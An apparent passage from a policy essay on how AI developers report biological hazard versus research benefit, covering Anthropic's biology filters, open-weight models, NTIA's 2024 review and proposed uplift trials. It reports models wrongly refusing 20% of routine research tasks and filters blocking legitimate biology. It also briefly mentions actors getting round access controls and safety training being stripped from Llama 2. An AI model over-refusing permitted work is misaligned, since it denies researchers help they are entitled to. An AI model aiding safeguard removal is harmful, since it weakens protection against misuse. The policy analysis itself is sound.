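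Replacing filters with a model's own judgement also has drawbacks. When Wintermute and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to decide whether each task was acceptable, it wrongly rejected 20% of routine tasks, compared with 4% when it was asked to do them. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. Detection improved slightly while false alarms rose sharply, but these figures are uncertain because filters blocked so many tasks first.

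Measuring benefit could have made more difference to the professional research that remained blocked after August. Making the filter more accurate will not help virologists if the developer has set it to block virology. When Anthropic blocked dual-use work, it was choosing how much research to give up for additional safety, and hazard tests alone could not settle that choice.

Better evidence might also have changed the order of work. Anthropic fixed its handling of everyday health and education questions before it let professionals apply for access. That order is defensible, because these questions may have been the most numerous and were surely the easiest to allow safely. But a company that counts fallbacks will naturally start with the most common ones. If Anthropic had estimated the research lost each week, it might have opened the verification programme to applications sooner.

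### The developers' reply

Anthropic has a good answer to the charge that the June launch of Fable 5 harmed biologists. Before it, the best Claude model available to most of them was Opus 4.8, and afterwards Anthropic's apps sent blocked questions to Opus 4.8. Biologists missed an improvement that other users received, but they still had the model they had used before. This defence is weaker for Opus 5.5, which launched with stricter safeguards than Opus 5. Scientists had to choose between accepting more refusals from the newer model and staying with the older one.

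The company also has evidence that some researchers' requests deserve suspicion. On 10 September it published a threat assessment of five cases between December and August in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that two of the cases involved researchers seeking help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Scientists doing this work make a pathogen more capable in order to study it and its potential to start a pandemic.

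In the conclusion that Bettelheim and Owens quote, Anthropic linked "significant dual-use research efforts" to governments it considers a concern, and said that these actors regularly get round its access controls. It did not present the cases as proof that Claude had brought an attack closer. The cases are still a problem for critics who want models to trust anyone doing recognisable science, because a request can be competent, professional and connected to an actual research project, and still come from people the developer has reason not to help.

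But five cases in nine months are weak support for blocking almost all biology. They are only the cases Anthropic found and chose to publish, so they are little evidence of how common such requests are. A much narrower filter would also cover the field of the two gain-of-function cases, so those cases don't justify blocking people's questions about their blood tests.

The cases more strongly support checking who is asking. Anthropic concluded that it needs account and institutional information to judge whether a user is legitimate, and enough stored data to spot misuse. The Life Sciences Verification Program is based on this reasoning, which many of its critics would accept in principle. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a public assistant and a restricted service for verified scientists should be held to different standards.

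Vetting also has weaknesses. Marshall and colleagues warn that users may share or fake credentials, and that intentions are harder to verify than identity. A state weapons programme may be able to apply through a real institute that has qualified staff and a plausible project. A legitimate scientist at a small start-up or little-known university may have more trouble proving who they are, and would remain subject to the public filter until they did.

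## The case made by advocates of open models

A scientist who can't pass a developer's vetting can instead download a model with open weights and run it in the laboratory. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns a question into an answer. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can use the model, modify it and pass it on. Users can reach a closed model such as Claude only through a website, app or programming interface, where the company can filter their requests. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

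Supporters of open weights have more to lose from a report that covers only hazard. When a closed model does worryingly well on a hazard test, the company can add a filter or restrict access to vetted users, and other researchers keep part of the benefit. A developer that publishes weights can't do this, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch the filter off. If the hazard is serious enough, the developer's main remaining option is to keep the weights closed, which loses all the added benefits of openness, and system cards don't report that loss.

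### What openness adds for a biologist

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main benefits. Users can run an open model on their own machines, so a drug company need not send its unpublished compounds to anyone. They can also retrain the model on their own data and keep the same version indefinitely, which makes results easier to reproduce, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Laboratories with downloaded weights would also have kept working in June, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for everyone.

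Advocates also cite cost. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, argues that organisations could use cheap specialised models for most work and save the most expensive ones for the hardest problems. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories.

Kapoor and colleagues also describe limits to these benefits. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and few developers release that data. Developers of open models see less of how people use their models, which makes the models harder to improve.

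Nobody who signed the letter quantified any of this for biology. The benefit of openness should be measured against the best closed alternative, and the difference may be small. Suppose a closed model cuts a ten-day analysis to four days, but its filter blocks three projects in ten, so it saves an average of 4.2 days per project. A less capable open model that works on every project cuts the analysis to five days. It saves five days per project, but only 0.8 days more than the closed model. If the filter blocked only one project in ten, the closed model would save an average of 5.4 days and would be the better choice.

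### The marginal-risk argument

In early 2024 the main argument against restricting open weights was that nobody had shown how much danger they added. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the added danger and applied them to seven earlier studies of misuse. The biosecurity study, by Gopal and colleagues (2023), examined whether people without training could use a language model to obtain a pandemic pathogen.

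| Step | What an analyst has to establish | Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on the biosecurity study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Clear |
| Existing risk | How likely the harm is without open models | Missing |
| Existing defences | What already stands in an attacker's way | Partial, with no mention of controls on raw materials or DNA synthesisers |
| Marginal risk | What open models add to the internet and to closed models | Missing |
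| Ease of defence | Whether society could counter the added risk | Missing, because the study proposed liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | Missing |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the study had not demonstrated an increase in biological risk, not that the risk was low. They also cited two experiments from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack.

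The argument depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose a serious attack attempt succeeds 1 time in 1,000 with the internet alone, 4 times with the best open model already available, and 5 times with a new one. The new model adds 4 successes per 1,000 attempts compared with the internet, but only 1 compared with what attackers can already download. The smaller figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to release the new model, since withholding it would leave the old one available. But a series of releases that each added 1 would produce the same fivefold increase without any single release looking dangerous.

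Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is an incomplete guide to release. It provides no method for weighing benefit against risk, and it leaves out what is lost when a model is not released. The best-known case for openness could therefore be used to show that a risk had not been proven, but like the developers' safety frameworks, it offered no way to decide whether a proven risk was worth taking.

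### The 2024 government report

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, came closer to weighing hazard against benefit. President Biden had ordered it to review the benefits and risks of open weights, and in July 2024 it advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them.

NTIA's *Background* chapter uses the same definition of "marginal" for risks and benefits. Either counts as marginal only if it is greater than with closed models, with other technology, and with weights already released. NTIA acknowledged that existing evidence made all three comparisons hard to assess.

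NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that the government choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and prepare possible responses. It said officials should fully consider benefits when setting the thresholds, and should consider intervening when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. This goes further than OpenAI's thresholds, which consider only harm. However, NTIA did not say how to measure the marginal risks or benefits, and the public-safety benefits it listed were in cyber defence, AI safety research and auditing, not medicine.

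NTIA's finding on biology is out of date. Its *Public Safety* chapter stated that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help towards biological weapons than the internet did, though NTIA warned that future models might change this. Anthropic now treats its leading model as having CB-1 capabilities, and the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues did much better on computer-based biology tasks with models than without.

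In January 2025 President Trump told officials to end President Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. By summer 2026 the Trump administration was considering sanctions on the Chinese makers of open models, a trade blacklist, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with them. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration backed off for the time being after resistance from Silicon Valley.

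The voluntary testing framework that the White House previewed in August leaves out open models (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), although officials told companies they might add them later (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). The administration's position is therefore close to NTIA's advice not to restrict weights. But the reported reasons concern China and industry objections, and the reports mention no comparison of benefits with risks like the one NTIA recommended.

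At least one researcher on the cautious side also sees a strong case for openness. Elizabeth Seger led the work on *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which focused on the dangers of forthcoming models. In October 2026 she said the clearest argument for open models was to prevent power from becoming concentrated, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Biology tests do not measure that benefit, so it would not appear in a life-science chapter either.

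### Who should have to prove what

In 2026, an anonymous biologist criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay published by Cremieux. The essay is mainly about Anthropic's closed models and its calls for regulation, but its central argument also applies to open weights. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so showing that a model could do harm proves very little. The essay says that anyone who wants the government to restrict a model should have to show that its balance of benefit and harm is unusually bad.

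The biologist gives several reasons for placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Companies usually build products to meet demand, and few of these products have turned out to need restrictions in advance. People who cite aviation or drug regulation as models are choosing rules that lasted and overlooking failures, such as the US controls that once treated encryption as a munition. AI capabilities also grow gradually, which leaves time to respond to dangers as they appear.

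By this standard, a report on hazard alone could never justify restricting a model, because it contains no evidence about benefit. The demand is less radical than the essay's tone suggests, since NTIA recommended a similar test in 2024. It would also change the result in many cases. A developer or government that considers only hazard will tend to restrict a model whose benefit nobody has measured. Under this standard, it would have to leave the model unrestricted, because it could not prove that the hazard outweighs the benefit.

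The biologist weakens this case by also arguing that intelligence alone can't speed up biology much, because researchers still have to wait for slow experiments on living systems. That is a reason to expect both less help for attackers, who also need laboratory work, and fewer new medicines. The biologist nevertheless thinks frontier models could save millions of lives. Both views can be right if the benefit builds up over decades, but then blocking one model for a few months does less harm than the biologist implies.

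### A separate complaint about the hazard tests

In the same essay, the biologist also criticizes Anthropic's hazard tests, doubting that a multiple-choice virology exam measures danger and objecting that outsiders can't inspect the questions, settings or answers behind most of the other tests. Fixing these problems would not show what vaccine researchers lose when a developer withholds a model, so the lack of benefit figures needs a separate remedy, such as a published trial of those researchers.

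*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) makes the complaint about hazard in more detail. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the level that would signal significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. If scores stopped at 100%, no model could have reached that level. Readers could not tell whether they did, because Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Developers withhold some details because they might help an attacker, but it is hard to see how knowing the maximum score would help one.

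Ho and Berg also noted that the tests left out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. Hong and colleagues have since tested laboratory skill, and their main result gives the sceptics some support. Yet Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger. People who distrust the hazard estimates can therefore still support precautions, and those who accept the estimates may still want to know the precautions' downsides.

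The biologist's most concrete evidence is about benefit. Because the hazard tests are private, the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a benchmark Anthropic published to measure skill at analysing biological data. In one question, the model must identify which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes are from mice. In another, the supposedly contaminated sample shows no trace of the contaminant. The biologist checked only some of the questions and concedes that a few of the criticisms may be mistaken. If the criticisms are right, they are a reason to be careful with Anthropic's scores on useful biology, but only indirect evidence about its hazard tests.

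### Replies from the cautious side

The strongest reply to the burden-of-proof argument is that nobody can recall published weights. The companies behind the July letter concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same point in the company's *Our position on open-weights models*, although he opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

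A hypothetical example shows why this matters even to someone who weighs benefit and harm equally. Suppose a model is equally likely to save a net 1,000 lives a year or to cause a net 500 deaths a year, and a year of testing would reveal which. Publishing the weights immediately saves 250 lives a year on average, or 1,250 over five years. Testing first, and publishing only if the result is good, saves 1,000 lives a year for four years in half of cases, or 2,000 on average. A company that kept the weights private could offer the model during the test and withdraw it if the result was bad, which raises the average to 2,250.

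Immediate publication does more good than harm on average, but it is still the worst of the three choices. This result depends on the test being informative. If nobody learned anything from a year of testing, waiting would only lose the 250 lives that publication would have saved in the first year.

A further problem for advocates is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A hazard score measured without safeguards is an upper limit on what the public can get from a closed model, but it is close to what any determined user can get from an open one, so supporters of openness can't dismiss such a score as artificial.

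Users can also add abilities that the developer left out. Within a month of the release of Evo, an open DNA model, someone had retrained it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, according to a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that NTIA quotes. The Center offered this as a warning that users can reverse a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability. But gene therapists also use these viruses, so it is equally an example of the customisation that supporters of open weights value.

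Amodei also rejects the July letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. The letter makes this claim about cybersecurity and does not discuss biological weapons. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defence would take years. He wants compulsory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions. The tests he lists cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, so a model's usefulness would still not formally count in the decision.

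Marginal risk also changes as models improve. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that, by the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, leading open models now trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Claude Opus 4 prompted stronger safeguards in May 2025. If the lag in biology was similar, open models reached its level by about March 2026. In that case, withholding another model at that level would now achieve little, which supports the case for openness.

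For new capabilities, the same delay is a reason for caution. NTIA hoped that closed models would give governments early warning of what open ones would soon be able to do. But the trial by Hong and colleagues took more than a year to organise and run, so at the current pace an open model could match a closed one before anyone had measured how much the closed one helped. Gradual progress therefore leaves less time to respond than the anonymous biologist suggests.

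### What open developers publish

Many developers of open models report even less about hazard than their closed rivals. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological risk evaluations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or xAI. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, an F for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+.

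A company that got an F may still have run tests, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by. All four companies also got a D or D- for sharing information. In 2023, by contrast, developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed ones on an index that Kapoor and colleagues cite, although the two indexes measure different things.

The Institute's index doesn't grade evidence of benefit, so it can't show whether these companies do any better there, though their low marks for sharing information are not encouraging. If a company publishes evidence of neither hazard nor benefit, its report is balanced only because it omits both.

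Openness partly makes up for the missing evidence, because outsiders can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission. Independent tests of hazard often come late, since testers may get the weights at the same time as an attacker, but timing matters much less for tests of benefit. A university could give an open model to half of a group of biologists and keep the same version for the whole trial, which is difficult with closed models that companies replace every few months. Supporters of open weights could therefore produce much of the missing evidence themselves.

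## Proposals to report benefit alongside hazard

Outsiders depend heavily on what the developer of a closed model chooses to measure and publish. Several groups have proposed additions to developers' reports, ranging from an extra page of test scores to a public explanation of why a model's benefits justify its risks.

Lu and Lewis make the broadest argument for such changes in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, a 2025 article in *Trends in Biotechnology*. They argue that calling a technology dual-use leads policymakers to focus on preventing misuse and often obscures the benefits. Their proposals are mainly for governments to fund work that the market neglects (such as new antibiotics), set standards for testing biological models, and monitor where benefits could arrive sooner. They don't ask developers to put benefit figures in system cards, but such figures would make the monitoring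 much easier.

### Test scores and refusal rates

A section of scores on useful tasks is the easiest option for a developer, because most of the tests can run automatically. Anthropic has published one for its general-purpose models, and OpenAI has published one for the GPT-Rosalind series. These sections would be more informative for biologists if they compared the model with human experts.

SecureBio has a test that could provide this comparison for both benefit and hazard. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe says his work there aims to get the most out of AI for beneficial research while reducing the chance of hazardous misuse. His colleague Ben Mueller describes the test, World Class Biology, in the same post as a set of very hard problems that includes both harmless and dual-use material. Experts score below 15%. A developer could report its model's scores on the harmless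 and dual-use problems separately, each with an expert score. However, SecureBio built the test to detect when a model can replace a rare specialist, so even the harmless problems may not resemble most biologists' work.

Developers need to report refusal rates for both dangerous and routine requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones. Wintermute and colleagues also label each task by biosafety level, type of organism and kind of risk. A developer could use these labels to report, for example, that its filter blocks 5% of routine tasks involving harmless bacteria and 60% of those involving dangerous viruses. They don't say what the right rate is, but they offer journal standards as a reference point. All their routine tasks come from published research, so refusing one means applying a stricter standard than the journals did.

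Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, proposes keeping four figures separate:

- accuracy on ordinary biology questions
- the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards interfere with
- how much more often they interfere with risky requests than with harmless ones
- the share of questions about hazardous knowledge that users still get answered correctly

The developer would also set a limit on interference with legitimate requests, such as 20%, before testing. In Mahato's experiments, two of six combinations of a model and an added filter met that limit on one set of biology questions. On a new set, the upper ends of the estimated interference rates for the same two combinations were 52% and 41%, so neither met the limit. A developer that chose its own questions could easily choose ones that made its system look better.

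Mahato also found that the added filters did not help distinguish risky requests from harmless ones. Both successful combinations used Claude Opus, and Anthropic's own safeguards made the distinction. One added filter had no effect, and the other made the result slightly worse. A report should therefore state which safeguard produced each refusal, or a company may keep a filter that only adds delay.

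SecureBio already publishes both refusal figures for many companies' models, while Meta's Muse Spark scorecard has only the one for dangerous biology questions.

### Matched trials

Vaccaro and colleagues want system cards to give results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with the uplift ratio and its range of uncertainty. This requires trials with people, which take more work for a developer than automated tests. The proposal covers only harmful tasks, but the same measure works for useful ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also uses "uplift" for beneficial gains, since a gain in ability can be good or bad depending on who gets it and what they do with it.

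Anthropic has partly adopted the proposal for hazard, reporting an uplift ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a virus reconstruction task. But Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks, and only OpenAI released the data from its study. None of the 2026 system cards compared earlier includes a matching trial for legitimate research.

A matched design would make the same kind of comparison on a useful task and a harmful one (or a safe substitute for it). It would need separate tasks because Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results on benign tasks don't readily carry over to malicious ones. For example, an attacker has to conceal the work and often can't check whether it is succeeding.

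Trials of hazard and benefit could share much of their cost. METR reports that most of the cost of the eight-week laboratory trial was fixed, so adding another model would have been straightforward once the participants were in place. Adding another task would cost more than adding a model, but the same staff could run both tasks in the same laboratory. METR suggests that companies pool money for such trials or that government AI safety institutes run them.

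The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 50 experts, similarly proposes a rapid testing service to measure uplift on biological tasks and track how it changes. One participant complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had used models from 2022. The service would publish its main findings and share sensitive details through protected channels. It could also test useful tasks, although the meeting was about risk.

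*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for people with different levels of expertise. If a model made 90 novices 1.1 times as productive and ten specialists three times as productive, the average would be about 1.3, which describes neither group. The paper also warns against comparing estimates from different kinds of study. If a report put a ratio for hazard from a written test next to a ratio for benefit from a laboratory trial, readers would naturally compare them, although they measure different things.

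### Tests of defensive uses

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, proposes that model cards include sections on abilities that would make the world safer. For biology, these would cover speeding up vaccine development, distributing protective equipment and improving disease surveillance. General life-science scores would not be enough, because someone has to work out which tasks would help in a pandemic.

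BlueDot suggests breaking vaccine development into steps, from reading the literature to running clinical trials, then finding the steps that hold the process up. Each of these becomes a test with a measurable result. In one example, the model receives the genome of a new pathogen and must find the ten earlier papers most relevant to a vaccine. BlueDot also suggests asking researchers to keep a two-week log of every time an AI tool fails them, and building tests from the failures. It estimates that two people could produce a first batch of tests in a month.

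Biosecurity researchers already use a similar method to test for hazard. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends matching tasks to the steps on a route to harm, so that the combined results indicate whether a model could complete the whole route. Major developers now use the benchmark in pre-release safety testing, according to Mueller. With an equivalent set of tests for vaccines, a developer could show which steps its model speeds up and which would still delay a response.

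Surveillance tests would need particular care with false alarms. According to the Federation of American Scientists, BioWatch, a US system for detecting biological attacks on cities, lost trust because naturally occurring microbes kept setting it off. Suppose a model checks sewage samples from 1,000 sites every week, and a dangerous new pathogen appears in one sample a year. If the model catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of clean samples, it will produce about 520 false alarms a year and at most one correct one. A report that gave only the 95% detection rate would badly mislead a health agency.

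The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) recommends a partnership between government and industry that could quickly provide AI tools in a biological emergency. Results from defensive tests would help officials decide which models to use. The report also calls for thresholds for AI capabilities in biology, but crossing one would trigger only risk assessment and mitigation. A matching rule for benefits could give vaccine laboratories early access to a model that passes a test of vaccine design.

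None of the system cards discussed so far has a section like the one BlueDot proposes. Anthropic's crop-defence exercise is the nearest equivalent. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme gives defenders access to a model but doesn't measure how much it helps them.

### A stated weighing of benefit and risk

The most demanding proposal is that developers publicly explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. The National Academies suggest a more cautious version for research, saying that a risk-benefit assessment "may be useful" when work meant to protect against biological agents could also help people misuse them. One precedent is the formal study of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific completed for the US government in 2016.

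*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply their risk acceptance criteria more consistently, so that outsiders could compare them. At present, one company may accept a risk that another considers too dangerous, and weighing benefits would add a second judgement that readers can't compare.

A formal model could make the reasoning easier to inspect. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats a release as a contest between a defender and an adversary. A public release gives both sides the new model, while early access gives it only to the defender, leaving the adversary one generation behind. In the paper's case study of five models, including Claude Mythos Preview, welfare depended on the gap in capability between the two sides rather than on how capable the models were. For each step from one model to the next, the paper repeats the calculation 150 times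 with different plausible inputs and reports how often early access is the best option.

Reporting ranges is more honest than giving a single answer, because readers can see how much the conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. But the ranges don't cover the possibility that the contest is a poor description of reality. The results for each release decision also measure only defence and attacks averted, so a company would need a separate estimate for a model that mainly helps to treat cancer.

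Anthropic has gone furthest towards adopting a stated weighing, with the risk-benefit determination in its risk reports.

### A one-page report for an imaginary model

The model and results on the page below are invented. The model has two versions, one for the public with a strict biology filter and one for vetted laboratories with a looser filter. Brackets show 95% ranges.

| Level | Benefit, public version | Benefit, vetted version | Hazard, public version | Hazard, vetted version |
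|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: share of 200 tasks completed | 52% (45–59%) | 70% (63–76%) | 2% (1–5%) | 60% (53–67%) |
| Uplift: speed at routine laboratory work, compared with existing tools | 1.3 times (0.9–1.8) | 1.8 times (1.3–2.6) | 1.1 times (0.8–1.6) | 1.6 times (1.1–2.3) |
| Uplift: original work by expert teams | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Consequences: lives saved or expected deaths in a year | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

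A refusal counts as a failure in both the benefit and the hazard scores, because the page describes what users can get from each version. In each uplift trial, 30 people used the public version, 30 used the vetted version and 30 used only existing tools. In the benefit trial, biologists did their normal work, while in the hazard trial, volunteers did a harmless substitute for a step in making a weapon. The ranges assume that people's speeds typically vary by a factor of two.

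The hazard columns would inform the decision on public release. Suppose the developer had promised to release a version to the public only if the upper end of its hazard uplift was below 2. The public version passes at 1.6, but the vetted version fails at 2.3 and can't be released to the public, however much it helps biologists.

The benefit columns would help in choosing a filter. A ten-day job takes about 5.6 days with the vetted version and 7.7 days with the public one, so the strict filter seems to add about two days to a biologist's work. The trial doesn't quite establish this, because the vetted version could be from slightly slower than the public one to twice as fast. But the strict filter lowered the score on useful tasks by 18 points, with a range of about 9 to 27, so some loss is very likely.

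Mahato's rule for comparing safeguards would help with the next step. Under this rule, one setting is better than another if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. Suppose engineers refine the public filter so that the useful score rises to 60%, the hazard score stays at 2% and the uplift results don't get worse. The new filter is better, and nobody has to weigh the research benefit against the risk. If the hazard score also rose to 4%, the rule would not rank the two filters. The developer would first need more than 200 tasks to tell whether the rise was real. If it was, someone would have to decide whether the extra help for scientists justified it.

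The page also supports giving the vetted version to some laboratories, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would get through the vetting. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends basing access on both the tool's risk and the kind of access each user would get. The framework is for specialised biological tools, but a developer could apply the same principle here. For example, a small laboratory could use the vetted version through a monitored interface without receiving the weights.

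The last two rows are blank for different reasons. METR thinks trials with expert teams are feasible, but researchers still have to develop and pilot the designs. Donoughe adds that the value of a new scientific idea usually becomes clear only much later. Nobody has a method for assessing consequences that could be checked before release. A developer could fill the blanks with experts' guesses, but readers might give those guesses the same weight as the trial results. Without trial results for expert teams, a developer judging whether the model could help experts create a novel weapon would have to rely on other evidence and take extra precautions.

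### Inflated figures and false precision

A company could use its benefit section as advertising. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for AI models, in biology and many other fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. These findings are a reason to be wary of a benefit figure that only the developer has measured.

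Independent testing is the obvious remedy, and it works best if the developer hasn't seen the questions. SecureBio reserves one of its hazard tests, ABLE, for independent assessment and doesn't license it openly. Benefit tests need the same protection because, as BlueDot explains, a good test can also be used to train a model, with the score as the reward. Training on a vaccine test might make a model better at designing vaccines, but its score would then overstate how well it handles an unfamiliar pathogen.

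Companies could also run several trials and publish only the best one. If each trial has a 5% chance of showing a benefit that doesn't exist, five trials have a 23% chance of producing at least one such result. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes register and review each hazard trial before it starts. Doing the same for benefit trials would make it much harder for a company to hide the disappointing ones.

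Outside testers aren't completely independent either. They need the developer's permission to test a closed model before release, and SecureBio's AI group began in response to demand from developers. Paying testers from a pooled fund, as METR suggests for trials, would at least keep any single company from punishing an unwelcome result by withholding money.

Independent figures can still give a false impression of precision. In the example, someone might divide the vetted version's benefit uplift of 1.8 by its hazard uplift of 1.6 and conclude that the model does slightly more good than harm. That would treat a day saved in making a plasmid as equal to a day saved in making a weapon. Mahato avoids this by never combining the four figures and by listing the strongest claim each result can support. The refusal results support the claim that some safeguards treat risky and harmless requests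 differently, but not that the safeguards removed dangerous content, because no automated grader was reliable enough to check the answers.

The Federation of American Scientists warns against assuming that a model's impressive answers will translate into laboratory results, or that the obstacles that limit people today will last. The same caution should apply to a developer's claims about both vaccines and weapons.

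### Who gains and who bears the risk

The people who gain from a model may not be the people it endangers, and a total can obscure this. A patient in Boston might get a new drug sooner, while a pandemic would also reach countries where nobody could use the model. Lu and Lewis criticise the dual-use frame partly because it encourages people to weigh aggregate risks against aggregate benefits. Their example is ultra-rare diseases, where commercial incentives can be too weak to produce treatments. A model could have a large total benefit without helping patients who have these diseases.

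Developers could reduce this problem by reporting benefits separately for different fields and kinds of institution. NTI wants to balance security with equitable access, so a developer reporting on a version restricted to vetted users could include how many applicants from small or poorer institutions it approved. If nearly all the approved users worked for large drug companies, the benefit figures would cover only a narrow group.

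Better figures can't settle whether the distribution is fair. Lu and Lewis propose that scientists, technologists and the public discuss the trade-offs together. When companies revise their safety frameworks, they could ask the public how much legitimate research a filter may block for a given reduction in risk. These revisions are less frequent than model releases, which currently come too often for public meetings before each one to be practical.

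### Using benefit to excuse a hazard

The most serious objection is that a large benefit figure would give executives a reason to release a model they should hold back. A partial remedy is to set the hazard limit before anyone sees the benefit results, as in the example, and use benefit only to choose among the options that meet it. METR similarly encourages companies to think in advance about which trial results would require safeguards, and to have them ready.

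The hazard limit would be harder to relax if one group decided whether each version met it, without seeing the benefit figures, and another group chose among the versions that passed. In their review of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored companies on a related measure, whether they had named people to advise and challenge management on risk. Amazon scored 10%. When a model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds, the report goes to the senior vice president of the team that develops it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then decides whether to release the model. Amazon doesn't clearly give anyone the job of arguing against release.

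Even with separate sign-off, a company could loosen the hazard limit itself, as quietly as Meta dropped its promise to weigh benefits. A public record that dates and explains every change would make this easier to notice.

Executives face commercial pressure to release a model whether or not the report covers its benefits. They already know what a delay would cost in sales, and they hear from customers who want the model. If they are going to weigh those considerations anyway, a published benefit figure at least gives outsiders something to check.
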